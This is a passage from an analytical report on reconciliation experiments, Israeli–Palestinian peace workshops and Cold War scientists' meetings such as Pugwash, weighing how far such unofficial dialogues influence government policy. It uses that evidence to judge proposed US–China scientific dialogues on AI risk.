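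### Acknowledging a wrong and acknowledging a danger

Shnabel and Nadler (2008) proposed that victims and perpetrators need different things before they will reconcile. Victims want respect because they have lost power and status, while perpetrators want acceptance because they fear that others see them as immoral.

In one of their experiments, 94 Israeli students imagined a dispute at work. An employee returns from two weeks' leave to find that they have been demoted and that their temporary replacement has been given the job permanently. Some students imagined being the demoted employee (the victim) and others the replacement (the perpetrator). Each then learned that the other person had praised either their professional skills or their interpersonal skills. Victims tended to be more willing to reconcile after praise for their professional skills, while perpetrators were more willing after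 praise for their interpersonal skills.

Later researchers had trouble repeating this result. Shnabel, Ullrich and Nadler (2022), in *The needs-based model of reconciliation*, report that an attempt with 144 American students did not reproduce the effect on willingness to reconcile. Baranski, Baskin and colleagues (2020), in *Many Labs 5*, then tested 2,738 students at eight universities. The office story again did not produce the effect. They also used a story about a student whose roommate finds someone else to share the rent, and here the two roles responded differently to the two kinds of message. But the victims became more willing to reconcile after acceptance than after respect, the opposite of what the theory predicted.

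The theory has done better in experiments on groups, though these were small. Shnabel, Nadler and others showed 62 Jewish and 60 Arab citizens of Israel speeches attributed to a representative of the other group. The speeches marked the anniversary of the 1956 Kafr Qasim massacre, in which an Israeli border patrol killed 43 unarmed Arab civilians. Arabs responded better to a speech about their right to live with respect, and Jews to one about accepting Jews as brothers. In a similar experiment about the Holocaust, with 65 Israeli Jews and 56 Germans, the Jews preferred the message of respect and the Germans the message of acceptance. The Jewish participants' preference apparently depended on whether their group had been the victim or the perpetrator, not on Israeli culture.

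These needs can also change within a single relationship. In a survey of 143 people on German–Israeli youth exchanges, *From the lab to the field and back* (Pesin-Michael, Ditlmann and Shnabel, 2024) found that Israelis who felt respected had better opinions of Germans, but it was those who felt accepted who stayed in touch afterwards. A follow-up experiment with 293 Israeli Jews suggested an explanation. Participants preferred respect from Germans when reminded of Nazi persecution, and acceptance when reminded of Israeli wrongs against Palestinians.

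Hameiri and Nadler (2017) studied something closer to the acknowledgment in a joint statement. Their participants were 777 Jews and 254 Palestinians. As Shnabel and colleagues describe it, Palestinians were more conciliatory if they believed that Israelis acknowledged the Nakba, the mass displacement of Palestinians in 1948, whether they already believed this or the researchers had led them to believe it. Israelis were similarly more conciliatory if they believed that Palestinians acknowledged the Holocaust. So what people think the other side acknowledges can matter a good deal, even if the other side makes no concession.

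But all these experiments are about past suffering, and most of them involve a victim and a perpetrator. Scientists who say that AI could escape human control are acknowledging a future danger to everyone, and the theory makes no clear prediction for that case.

If eminent scientists need something from each other, both sides may need respect. Shnabel and colleagues suggest that in relationships where rank matters a great deal, such as in an army, even perpetrators may respond better to respect than to acceptance, but they have not tested this. If they are right, and if senior scientists are similarly sensitive about their standing, a Western participant might achieve more by taking a Chinese laboratory's safety research seriously than by being friendly over dinner.

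### From teammates to strangers

Contact may change a participant's attitude only toward the people they met. Mousa (2020), in *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq*, tested this with Christians whom the Islamic State group (ISIS) had driven from their homes. Many Iraqi Christians believed that their Muslim neighbours had been complicit. Mousa recruited Christian amateur football teams for two-month leagues and randomly assigned each team three extra players, either all Christian or all Muslim. The number of Christian players with usable data ranged from 183 to 459, depending on the measure.

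Having Muslim teammates made a large difference in and around the league. Christians on mixed teams were 26 percentage points more likely to vote for a Muslim from another team to receive a sportsmanship prize, and 13 points more likely to say they would not mind joining a mixed team the next season. Six months after the league ended, they were 49 points more likely to be training with Muslims.

Their behaviour towards Muslim strangers hardly changed. Mousa gave every player an $8 voucher for a restaurant in Mosul, a mostly Muslim city a 40-minute drive away, and invited them to a mixed social evening with their families. Players from mixed teams were not detectably more likely to use the voucher or to attend. They did not become more comfortable with the idea of Muslim neighbours, or less inclined to blame Muslim civilians for what Christians had suffered.

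Part of the gap may arise because driving to Mosul takes more time and nerve than voting for a prize. Mousa also found signs that players on successful mixed teams became more tolerant of strangers. The analysis was exploratory, which makes a fluke more likely, but perhaps an exceptionally good experience with teammates does more to change attitudes toward strangers than an ordinary one.

Other studies also give reason for caution. In 2019 Elizabeth Levy Paluck, Seth Green and Donald Green reviewed contact studies that used random assignment and measured outcomes after a delay. Mousa draws on their review and notes that only a few contact studies involve groups in conflict. Contact also has much weaker effects on ethnic prejudice than on prejudice against groups such as elderly or disabled people.

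An American who attends IDAIS may likewise come to trust the Chinese scientists there, and perhaps others in the field, without thinking any better of Chinese companies or officials. This could be the right response, because the scientists do not decide what the companies and ministries do.

To influence policy, a change in the participants must also spread to people at home who have never met the other side. Mousa found only weak evidence of this. Among 121 local residents, those with more exposure to the leagues believed more strongly that ethnic and religious divisions are arbitrary, but people who already believed this may have been keener to watch mixed teams. Cuhadar and Dayton describe research in which people who merely knew of friendships between the groups were less prejudiced. This offers some support for publicising scientists' collaborations.

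But the benefits of publicity can be fragile. Bruneau and Saxe cite a 2010 experiment by Paluck in the Democratic Republic of Congo, where a radio soap opera showed members of different ethnic groups making peace. Its good effects disappeared when listeners also heard the other side's views on a talk show. The same could happen when American officials read a reassuring statement from Chinese scientists, because they will also read many less reassuring statements from China.

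### From experts to officials

Politicians sometimes act on what experts tell them. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments in Brazil, where mayors have considerable power over local policy. In one, 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, guessed how much a programme for young children would improve test scores. They could then give up lottery tickets to learn what a real study had found, and on average were willing to give up tickets worth about $36. Those who saw the results generally moved their guesses towards them, and further if the study was large, but about a quarter did not change their guesses.

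The other experiment measured what local governments did. At a convention in 2016, the researchers invited 881 of 1,818 mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on studies showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. About 38% of the invited mayors came. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked local officials whether their municipality was sending the letters. In the control group, 32% were. Attending the session raised the chance by 10 percentage points, but because most invited mayors didn't attend, being invited raised it by only about 4 points.

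This result favours the theory that experts influence policy through knowledge and access, because the mayors changed what they did without improving their relations with anyone. But the research itself may not have persuaded them. The session may have worked by telling mayors that reminder letters existed, although a third of the control group already used them. Hjort and colleagues also accept that a recommendation without evidence might have had the same effect.

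Reminder letters are an easy case because they are cheap, a mayor can order them without much help, and researchers had already tested them in several countries. A government considering a delay to a powerful AI system would have to give up possible economic and military advantages and win over companies and several of its own agencies. It would also have to rely on forecasts about something that has never happened. The mayors heard a single message at an event organised by their own association. A minister who asks about AI will also hear from companies with money at stake and from scientists who think the danger is imaginary.

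The mayors also didn't need to know each other's plans, because a town that sends reminder letters collects more tax whatever the next town does. Governments that see AI as a race are more like mayors whose letters would work only if neighbouring towns sent them too. Those mayors would also need to know what their neighbours were planning, so a talk about the research would not be enough.

### What the experiments leave untested

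None of these researchers told officials that experts on the other side fear the same danger, which is the message of a joint statement. Hearing this could make an American official more confident that China would accept limits on AI, but it could also backfire if the official decides that any limit with Chinese support must be good for China.

Researchers could test this without access to anyone very senior by sending congressional staff one of two briefings, chosen at random. Both would set out American scientists' warnings about loss of control, but only one would add that leading Chinese scientists had signed the same warnings. The staff would then estimate the chance that China would delay a dangerous system if the United States did, and say whether they would support an American delay. If the added sentence raised their estimates but not their support, the obstacle would probably be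 incentives, and more acknowledgment would achieve little. A matching experiment with Chinese officials would be harder to arrange and its results harder to interpret, because officials might write what they thought their superiors wanted.

These experiments provide no evidence on the middle steps of transfer. The studies of workshops, listening and football examined participants' own views and behaviour. The Brazilian experiment examined conduct, but it began with experts who already had an audience of officials. None of these researchers randomly chose which influential people would attend a dialogue and then recorded whether they briefed their governments, whether official language changed or whether new talks followed.

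A dialogue could influence policy even if average effects are modest, because it may need to succeed with only one official. Suppose four participants each brief a different official, and each briefing has a 10% chance of leading to action. If the officials decide independently, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. If they all defer to the same superior, it could be as low as 10%. Much depends on who the participants know and how their government makes decisions, and experiments on students and amateur footballers provide no information about either.

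## Evaluations of Israeli–Palestinian and other peace workshops

Supporters of unofficial talks often point to the 1993 Oslo agreement between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO). According to openDemocracy's *Intimate enemies*, the agreement secured mutual recognition and a period of limited Palestinian self-rule, but put off decisions about borders, refugees and Jerusalem. By then, Herbert Kelman had been bringing Israelis and Palestinians together for about two decades, and he believed this work had helped. If he was right, unofficial meetings contributed to an official commitment, a step the experiments did not examine.

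### The workshops and the Oslo agreement

Kelman (1995) argued in *Contributions of an unofficial conflict resolution effort to the Israeli-Palestinian breakthrough* that the workshops had prepared people to negotiate, given the negotiators information and ideas, and helped create a political atmosphere in which both sides were open to a new relationship.

The agreement came out of a different set of unofficial meetings, sponsored by Norway, between Israeli academics and people affiliated with the PLO (Çuhadar and Dayton 2012, *Oslo and Its Aftermath*). The academics, Yair Hirschfeld and Ron Pundak, began meeting a senior PLO official, Ahmed Qurei, in Norway in January 1993. Israel's deputy foreign minister, Yossi Beilin, knew about the meetings. In May the Israeli government sent the head of its foreign ministry, which made the talks official, though still secret. The two sides signed the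 agreement in September.

Oslo is therefore good evidence that an unofficial meeting can turn into an official negotiation. It is weaker evidence for Kelman's method, because the people in Norway soon began drafting an agreement, which workshop participants were not supposed to do.

Kelman's claim about people is the easiest of the three to check. Four of his Palestinian participants joined the official negotiating team in 1991. That team negotiated openly, mostly in Washington, while PLO leaders reached the Oslo agreement through a separate channel that they hid from most of the team. Kelman also chose participants who were already influential, so some of them would probably have become negotiators anyway.

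The claim about ideas needs an example of something in the agreement that came from the workshops. Interim self-rule does not qualify, because Israel and Egypt had already agreed on a version of it in the 1978 Camp David Accords. Rouhana found no clear evidence for any of the three claims.

The claim about political atmosphere is the most plausible, but also the hardest to test. Before the peace process, Israeli law banned citizens from meeting PLO representatives. Palestinians would attend Rouhana and Kelman's workshops only if the PLO approved and one of its members took part. The Israelis who met that member included members of parliament, a former ambassador and a future minister. Rouhana thinks that hundreds of such meetings, many organised by Europeans, may have built enough support among the Israeli elite to make negotiating with the PLO less risky for the government.

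But Rouhana finds no evidence that the meetings pushed the government into negotiating. Israel probably had more important reasons: the PLO was weak after the Gulf War, the Soviet Union had collapsed, the United States dominated the region, and Israel faced continuing confrontation with Palestinians in the occupied territories. The workshops may have made it easier for Israel to act on a decision it had reached on other grounds. Kriesberg, a sociologist who studied the mediators involved before and after Oslo, similarly argues that powerful intermediaries and unofficial facilitators made different contributions at different stages. Dialogues between AI scientists could similarly make official talks politically easier once a government wants them.

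The years after 1993 also show that an official commitment can't guarantee much about conduct. Kelman writes in *Conflict Resolution and Reconciliation* that a partnership began to emerge after Oslo, especially between leaders. But new attitudes towards the other side existed alongside the old distrust, which later events could revive. Talks on a final settlement failed at Camp David in 2000, and a second Palestinian uprising, or intifada, began that autumn.

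### What the organisers planned

Çuhadar and Dayton studied how dialogue organisers expect to influence official talks. They inventoried 79 unofficial Israeli–Palestinian projects from 1992 to 2004, grouping them by period and aim. They also interviewed 19 organisers and held two meetings, in Istanbul and Washington, with 20 more.

| | Before Oslo | From Oslo to the second intifada | After the second intifada began |
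|---|---|---|---|
| Meant to produce proposals or other results | 7 | 28 | 9 |
| Meant to improve relationships | 3 | 14 | 14 |
| Meant to do both | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| All projects | 10 | 44 | 25 |

Because the periods differ in length, the mix of projects is more informative than the totals. While official talks continued, 64% of projects aimed only at proposals or other results. After the talks collapsed, the share fell to 36%, and organisers turned from elites towards ordinary citizens. The state of the official talks evidently shaped the dialogues, which makes it harder to tell how much influence the dialogues had.

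Most organisers hoped to influence governments by inviting the right people. Çuhadar and Dayton found that the organisers had only vague ideas of what those people would do afterwards, and that most showed little interest in learning how official decisions were made. They also disagreed about who the right people were. One organiser wanted only members of the elite, another preferred technical experts with political connections, and another thought journalists would spread ideas best, but nobody had tested these beliefs.

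The organisers' views of the conflict may have affected what they tried to transfer. Of the 39 people in the study, 35 saw psychological causes, such as distrust and prejudice, as central to the conflict. Only eight mentioned unequal power or the Israeli occupation, and Palestinians were more likely to do so. Some who considered the occupation crucial still worked only on prejudice, perhaps because donors were more willing to fund that.

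Organisers seldom planned their projects together, and some said that competition for money discouraged this. Nearly half of the organisers worried about inviting the "usual suspects", people who already favoured peace.

One Israeli organisation, which had run a dialogue on the future of Jerusalem, passed on its ideas much more deliberately. It gave information and ideas to the American mediators before and during the Camp David summit, and the mediators tried out some of those ideas on the negotiators. The ideas therefore reached people who could use them, although the summit failed.

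### Water and Jerusalem

*Assessing transfer from track two diplomacy* (Çuhadar, 2009) compared four Israeli–Palestinian initiatives on water and Jerusalem. The study distinguishes an unofficial meeting's effects on the process of negotiation, such as a negotiator understanding the other side's problem better, from its effects on the outcome, such as a proposal from the meeting ending up in an agreement or a policy.

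The initiatives had more success influencing the process of negotiations than the outcome. They relied mainly on influential participants, but this was not enough to change an outcome. Çuhadar found only one occasion when ideas reached the outcome. On that occasion, the organisers had carried out their transfer plans well, the negotiators were open to outside information, and there was political willingness to act.

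Çuhadar and Dayton, drawing on the same study, write that organisers and participants also had to visit mediators, work closely with particular negotiators, or arrange for people from the unofficial talks to attend the official ones, often as advisers. Such direct contact seemed to work best. Inviting a scientist whom ministers respect is therefore not enough, because the scientist also has to find the official working on the problem.

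Water is the closer parallel to AI safety, because much of the discussion depends on technical experts and better water management can benefit both sides. One organiser told Çuhadar and Dayton that if people learned to save water, there would be enough for everyone.

Jerusalem leaves less room for such solutions. Dumper, in *The Middle East Peace Process*, points out that negotiators cannot trade holy sites as they might trade mineral resources, or divide a mosque or synagogue between enemies without destroying its meaning. *Peace Talks on Jerusalem* (2013) describes how the Palestinians demanded full sovereignty at Camp David and rejected several substitutes. One was a presidential compound in the Old City, which Yasser Arafat, the PLO leader, called a "small island surrounded by Israeli soldiers".

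Despite these differences, Çuhadar found similar patterns of transfer for both issues. This is a reason for scientists not to assume that governments will adopt a solution because experts agree on it. Hydrologists can agree on how much water an aquifer holds while their governments still dispute who owns it. AI raises both technical and political problems too. American and Chinese scientists could develop a better test for dangerous behaviour that both countries could use. But delaying a model that fails the test may mean giving up a lead over the other country, and no test can determine how much that lead is worth.

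Çuhadar also identified asymmetry as a barrier to transfer, which suffered when people and ideas from an initiative reached the negotiations more through one side than the other. For example, an Israeli adviser might spend a year discussing a plan with Palestinians and come to believe they accept it. If none of those Palestinians is advising the Palestinian negotiators, the negotiators may first see the plan at the table and take it for an Israeli demand.

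A dialogue on AI could have the same problem. If Chinese participants can brief senior officials while American participants reach only a few congressional staff, the Chinese government may think an idea has more American support than it does. Rouhana warns of a related mistake, in which participants treat the reactions of their unofficial counterparts as a sign of what the other side's officials would accept.

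### Evidence from other conflicts

In a 2005 book, the psychologist Ronald Fisher looked for transfer in a wider range of cases, comparing nine violent and long-running conflicts in which organisers had held problem-solving workshops or similar meetings. The cases included meetings in England between Afrikaners and the African National Congress from 1987 to 1990, and talks between Georgians and South Ossetians. Çuhadar and Dayton report that Fisher concluded such efforts often helped peacemaking, and that in later work he found them most useful before official negotiations begin.

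Nine conflicts are stronger evidence than one, but Fisher chose conflicts where workshops had taken place and did not compare them with similar conflicts that had none. The later work drew on cases where official negotiations had followed, so it can suggest how unofficial talks contributed to those negotiations, but not how often such talks produce no result. Fisher was also not a detached judge, because he had developed a workshop method of his own.

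Paffenholz and Hashem judged that transfer had mostly failed in the wars in Yemen and Syria, but they give several examples of it. In 2018 a group of Yemeni women advised the United Nations envoy at peace talks near Stockholm. One member recalled that the envoy met them each morning before the negotiations, told them how the talks were going and heard their suggestions. The envoy's office confirmed that the group had delivered strategy papers and proposals. Another person present said parts of the resulting roadmap came directly from the women's recommendations. There is strong evidence that the women advised an official, and comparing their papers with the roadmap could show whether they also influenced its wording.

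Syrian women activists won a commitment from the UN envoy's office that women would make up at least 30% of a committee on the country's constitution. Women ended up holding 28% of the seats. This result is unusually clear because the activists asked for something countable.

In a less successful attempt, a group of Syrian experts met twice, and the UN envoy passed their recommendations, without names, to the government and the opposition. One participant guessed that the government had "binned" them and that the opposition might have used some. Nobody ever told the group what happened, so even the participants cannot say whether the attempt failed.

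In several of these cases, UN envoys carried ideas from unofficial meetings to the warring parties. In Yemen, an envoy's office asked one organisation to hold meetings on particular subjects, sent an observer and received reports. The United States and China have no mediator between them on AI, so their scientists have to reach each government separately.

Another organisation working on Yemen took an approach that may be more relevant to China. Its staff found Saudi and Emirati officials hard to reach, so they talked to think tanks and universities in those countries, expecting the governments to pay attention. One person involved acknowledged that this did not necessarily change minds, but said it could help them raise possibilities and get a sense of what the governments were thinking. Meetings with state-backed Chinese institutes might achieve something similar, but foreigners might still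 have no proof that officials had listened.

Demand from officials was not enough when the official talks had stalled. The organiser who described close cooperation with the envoy's office in Yemen also said that there were no delegations or negotiations for the ideas to reach. This is compatible with Fisher's finding that unofficial talks are most useful before negotiations. Unofficial talks can prepare people for official talks that governments are likely to start, but the preparation may be wasted if governments never start them.

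### Why the evidence is biased

Much of the evidence about workshops comes from organisers and participants, who may have reputations and funding to protect. In Paffenholz and Hashem's study, several interviewees described the warring parties as uninterested in unofficial talks, but one interviewee, an organiser, called the Yemeni parties "receptive and responsive".

Selective publication can also make an ineffective method look successful. Suppose 100 workshops have no effect, and official talks happen to follow 20 of them. If the organisers publish accounts of 15 of those 20 but only eight of the other 80, official talks will have followed about two-thirds of the 23 published workshops.

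In a study that Rouhana describes, Bargal and Bar compared Arab and Jewish high-school students who had attended workshops with students who had not, in each year from 1984 to 1988. Participants' attitudes improved in some years and worsened in others, so publishing only a good year's results would have made the workshops look effective. Bargal and Bar suspected that political events had more influence than the workshops, although they also thought their questionnaires had missed some of the change.

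Confidentiality can hide successes as well as failures. Some of Paffenholz and Hashem's interviewees described their programmes but did not want the study to quote or even summarise what they said. They had good reasons, because participants, especially women, can face threats if people at home learn they attended. An official who took an idea from an unofficial meeting may also prefer to present it as the government's own. A lack of public evidence is therefore only weak evidence that the meetings had no effect.

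Evaluations may also cover only one side's experience. In *Tracking for peace*, De Vries and Maoz (2013) studied the obstacles to political influence through the experiences of Israeli-Jewish participants. Palestinian participants might have described different obstacles, particularly if they had less access to decision-makers or wanted something else from the meetings.

Rouhana thinks practitioners would tend to overestimate their influence even if they tried to be honest. Many organisers confuse the workshop with the wider conflict. They also assume that the two sides mainly have a problem of communication or perception, so they pay too little attention to power, ideology and disputes over resources. They can forget how few people they reach. A typical workshop has four to eight participants from each side, though thousands of others could have attended and might influence the public just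 as much.

Dumper, a political scientist at the University of Exeter, spent three decades in unofficial talks on Jerusalem and Palestinian refugees, and his account supports several of these points. He had assumed that parties who joined the talks wanted to compromise. He later decided that this was naive, and that Israel was so much stronger than the Palestinians that it had little incentive to make concessions. He had lost sight of this imbalance while absorbed in the details of possible agreements.

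Dumper had career reasons to continue. Over 25 years he received about £1.7 million in grants connected with the peace process, which paid for research, travel and conferences and helped him win promotions. As the process stalled, he kept receiving invitations to meetings that he thought foreign ministries were holding mainly to show that they were involved. He concluded that he had become a kind of "useful idiot", an academic whose presence made other people's projects look serious. But he knowingly accepted some of those invitations because the meetings helped his research.

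He also warns that participants often have similar class backgrounds and a Western education, which can make them feel more united than their societies are. AI dialogues could have the same weakness, since Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, who had long careers in America, may find it easier to agree with Western scientists than many Chinese officials would.

Hindsight may have made Dumper too harsh, since the failure of the peace process does not prove that the meetings had no influence. He reports that many ideas from the Canadian-led Jerusalem Old City Initiative appeared in American proposals at the 2007 Annapolis peace conference. He also believes that his network of Israelis, Palestinians and foreigners helped to keep people talking when violence in Jerusalem threatened to get out of control. Researchers could check the first claim against dated documents, but for the second they would have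 to guess whether people would have kept talking without the network.

Rouhana reports that Kelman argued in 1992 against judging workshops by whether peace followed, because unofficial meetings have different aims from official mediation. Unofficial meetings should make the parties more ready to negotiate, help them reach a satisfactory conclusion, and improve their relationship after an agreement. It would be unfair to blame a workshop for every decision that politicians made afterwards.

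This is a reasonable defence, but organisers who adopt it still have to show that the intermediate effects occurred and that their meetings caused them. Before a dialogue begins, they could record which subjects officials refuse to discuss, then check again a year later. If officials become more willing to discuss the subjects the dialogue covered, but not comparable ones it left out, the dialogue probably contributed to the change. If their willingness increases equally for both groups of subjects, a general improvement in relations is a better explanation.

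Harold Saunders, a former American diplomat who led several dialogues, thought social science might be the wrong tool for studying how ideas gain influence. According to Rouhana, he considered this more a matter for the history of ideas. That may be true, but historians also need records of who held an idea, when they held it and whom they told.

### When transfer is more likely

These evaluations suggest four conditions that make transfer more likely, but the evidence for them is thin. Çuhadar found just one clear effect on an outcome, and researchers usually identify the conditions after they know how the talks ended. Some of the conditions, such as governments being open to ideas and willing to compromise, would also help official negotiations succeed without any unofficial meetings. The following checklist can therefore help identify dialogues that had a good chance of influencing policy,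 but a dialogue that satisfies every item may still have had no effect.

- Access: Did participants have direct contact with the officials, negotiators or mediators working on the problem, and did they use it to pass on specific ideas?
- Timing: Were official talks under way or likely to start soon, so that the ideas had somewhere to go?
- Official demand: Had officials asked for outside ideas or shown that they were open to them, and were their leaders willing to act?
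- Symmetry: Did people with comparable influence take the same ideas to both governments?

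## Histories of Soviet–American scientists' meetings

Organisers of AI dialogues often cite the Cold War as a precedent, as the IDAIS scientists did in their Beijing statement. Soviet and American scientists kept meeting while their governments built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads, and the two governments later signed treaties on subjects the scientists had discussed. Some Soviet archives have since opened, so historians can check parts of the story against dated documents. Few other unofficial dialogues are so well documented, but the records still have gaps at the points that matter most.

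### Pugwash and its ties to governments

The best known of these meetings are the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs. They grew out of a 1955 manifesto in which Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and others warned of the dangers of nuclear war. Twenty-two scientists, four of them Soviet, attended the first conference in 1957. They met in the Canadian village of Pugwash because Cyrus Eaton, the businessman who paid for the meeting, had a lodge there. Money remained short for years. *History of Philanthropy Literature Review* (Karnofsky, 2019) quotes figures showing that the American group spent only about $20,500 in 1964. Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995 and still meets. In July 2026 it reported on a workshop in Rome about AI and nuclear weapons.

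Participants in the Pugwash conferences were supposed to speak as individuals and mostly avoided publicity. By the 1960s they divided into working groups at each conference, and each group wrote a report for everyone to discuss. Some of the most useful conversations took place in separate, smaller meetings, such as those of the Soviet-American Disarmament Study Group, an offshoot of Pugwash.

Soviet scientists could not accept invitations on their own authority. In January 1960 Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who ran Pugwash, proposed a meeting in Geneva to help resolve technical disagreements in the official talks on banning nuclear tests. The president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences then wrote to the Communist Party's Central Committee, proposing to send a delegation, and the committee's secretariat considered the proposal on 23 February. *The paradox of state strength* (Evangelista, 1995)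 cites the correspondence from the party's archive. At least one Soviet participant in Pugwash was also a KGB agent.

In *Article Review Forum No. 852*, a discussion of recent research on Pugwash, Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019) note that some American participants kept in close touch with the White House to show their Soviet counterparts that they had influence. In the early 1960s the State Department barred advisers to the government's arms control agency from holding separate meetings with Soviet scientists under Pugwash's auspices. Meanwhile, a Senate subcommittee portrayed Pugwash as a communist front.

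Participants have credited these meetings with great influence. In 1972 Mikhail Millionshchikov, who led the Soviet group, listed six agreements that he thought had resulted from Pugwash proposals, including treaties on nuclear tests, missile defence and biological weapons. Evangelista (2023) reproduces the list in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*. Millionshchikov drew it up to justify continued government support for the group, so he had good reason to overstate Pugwash's influence.

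### Sealed boxes and the test ban

In the early 1960s, seismologists could not always tell an underground nuclear explosion from a small earthquake at a distance, so the United States wanted to inspect the sites of suspicious tremors inside the Soviet Union. In August 1960 the Soviet government offered three inspections, while the Americans suggested 20. The Soviet government withdrew its offer in November 1961, saying that the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies", according to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*.

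At the Pugwash conference in London in September 1962, three American and three Soviet scientists tried to get around the problem by proposing that the Soviet Union accept a large network of automatic stations, each with a sealed seismometer that nobody on the spot could alter. An international authority would periodically receive these "black boxes" and read the recordings, so foreigners would get data from inside the country without having to live there.

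The Soviet government soon took up the idea, and by early 1963 its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was promoting black boxes as a way out of the deadlock. The Soviet Union was also offering three inspections a year again. The United States lowered its demand to seven before the talks stalled, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*. That summer the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed on the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited tests everywhere except underground and needed neither black boxes nor inspectors.

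The black-box proposal therefore reached the third step of transfer, official language, but did not become a commitment. Its influence on that language is uncertain, because Soviet officials could have developed the idea from either of two other sources. American negotiators had already suggested that unmanned stations might supplement manned ones, according to the newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). Official experts from both blocs had also met in Geneva in the summer of 1958 to study ways of detecting tests, including seismic methods, according to the National Security Archive's history of the treaty.

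The influence might even have run the other way, from the Soviet government to its scientists. The scientists needed permission to attend, so the government may have used them to float a proposal it could disown if the Americans objected. The public record would look much the same, with the scientists announcing the idea first and Khrushchev adopting it later. Soviet papers from the summer of 1962 could help settle this by showing whether officials were discussing sealed stations before the scientists left for London.

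The Cuban missile crisis is another possible cause. It took place in October 1962, weeks after the London conference, and gave both governments a strong reason to seek an agreement, regardless of what their scientists had said.

The six scientists' agreement that the boxes would work also left the main dispute unresolved, which was how many foreign inspectors a superpower should admit. Khrushchev wanted the boxes to replace most inspections. FAS reported at the time that the Americans regarded them as an addition to inspections and to their own detection systems. Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, told Parliament that the boxes might reduce the number of unexplained tremors but would not remove the need for verification.

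### The case against missile defence

In the 1960s both superpowers were working on anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which would shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. Many Soviet scientists and officials saw ABMs as purely defensive, but several American scientists had come to think they would make nuclear war more likely.

Suppose, for example, that each side has 1,000 missiles and builds a defence that can stop 200. The defence is of little use against a full attack, because 800 missiles still get through. But a side that strikes first and destroys 850 of its enemy's missiles faces only 150 in return, and its defence can stop them all. In a crisis, each side would therefore have a reason to strike first. Even in calmer times, each could cancel out the other's defence by building 200 more missiles, which would speed up the arms race without making anyone safer.

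Evangelista makes the fullest case that this argument passed from American scientists to the Soviet leadership, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), a book on peace networks from Khrushchev's time to Yeltsin's. The evidence is good for the first step, from American to Soviet scientists. Millionshchikov seems to have been deeply sceptical of the American argument in January 1964 and more sympathetic later that year, after further informal meetings. Two Americans who saw him before and after thought the meetings had changed his mind. This apparent change is better evidence of persuasion than a signature on a joint statement, because he started out unconvinced.

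Soviet participants and their superiors at the Academy also knew members of the small group that made arms control policy. When a Soviet scientist and a Soviet military official disagreed about missile defence at a 1967 conference, political leaders learned of the dispute. Soviet officials attended a meeting of the Disarmament Study Group that December. But historians have found very little direct evidence of scientists putting the case to the leaders themselves.

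The physicist Frank von Hippel wrote in *Arms Control Physics* (Physics Today, 1989) that Millionshchikov and another senior scientist, Lev Artsimovich, had helped to persuade their government. Others have repeated such claims with confidence. Von Hippel cites a footnote in a 1984 book chapter by Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat. Garthoff may have been right, but his footnote is an American's account rather than a record of what the Soviet leaders heard.

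In 1972 the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each to two defended sites. By then Soviet officials were using the argument about stability both in public and in private talks with the Americans. They may have believed it, or they may have learned which arguments Americans liked to hear.

There are at least two other explanations for the treaty. Soviet leaders also heard the case against missile defence from American officials, before and during the negotiations, and might have accepted it without the scientists. They may also have concluded that their own system would never work. Leonid Brezhnev, who had succeeded Khrushchev, wanted an arms control agreement to improve relations with the United States, and he would have lost little by giving up a system that didn't work to get one.

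How much difference the scientists made depends largely on this last point. If Soviet engineers were still hopeful about missile defence, somebody had to persuade the leadership to give up a promising weapon, and the scientists are the best candidates. The leadership probably needed little persuading if the engineers had already lost hope. The available evidence does not clearly favour either possibility. It supports the claim that views changed and makes it likely that scientists advised officials, but the chance that they influenced the treaty is closer to even.

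### American seismologists in Kazakhstan

The 1986 agreement between the Soviet Academy and the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, is much better documented. Several of the people involved told the story in *An appreciation* (von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues, 2025), a tribute to the Soviet physicist Evgeny Velikhov. Soviet records include the *CPSU CC Resolution* (1986), in which the Communist Party's Central Committee approved the plan.

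| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 August 1985 | Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, announces a halt to Soviet nuclear tests |
| October 1985 | Velikhov tells von Hippel at a conference in Copenhagen that Moscow would let foreigners place seismometers around its main test site, near Semipalatinsk |
| 28 May 1986 | The NRDC and the Academy agree to set up three stations near each country's main test site |
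| 25 June 1986 | Six senior Soviet figures, including the foreign and defence ministers, sign a memo on the plan |
| 9 July 1986 | The Central Committee endorses the agreement, and American scientists set up the first station in Kazakhstan |
| 8 August 1986 | A congressman shows the first recording to the US House of Representatives, which votes for a one-year halt to all but the smallest American tests if the Soviet halt continues |

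On the Soviet side, this case reached the last step, a change in the government's conduct. The Soviet government had called inspectors spies, but it let Americans operate instruments less than 200 kilometres from its main test site. The seismologists installed the first station on the day of the resolution, according to *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*, an account of the project, so they must have been in the country before the Central Committee formally gave its approval.

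Von Hippel and colleagues recall strong opposition in the Politburo, the party's highest body, to opening up without a matching American step. If they are right, the scientists were not just carrying out a plan the whole leadership had already accepted. Velikhov had signed the agreement and urged the Americans to come within about a month, which left his opponents little time to stop it.

The same resolution is also evidence that the government used the project for publicity. It ordered the party's propaganda department to promote the "Soviet Union's new move" through an interview with Velikhov in *Pravda* and a television report featuring the American scientists. In the Los Angeles Times' *UC San Diego Seismologists*, one of the seismologists spoke of "a strong suspicion" that the Soviets had reasons other than science, but still thought the team could do valuable experiments.

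Gorbachev's own aims are the main rival explanation. He had stopped testing two months before the conversation in Copenhagen and wanted the United States to stop too. American officials had long argued that nobody could verify a test ban, and the NRDC wanted to prove them wrong. The scientists gave Gorbachev a way to pursue a goal he seems to have already had. They probably made the demonstration happen sooner and convince more Americans.

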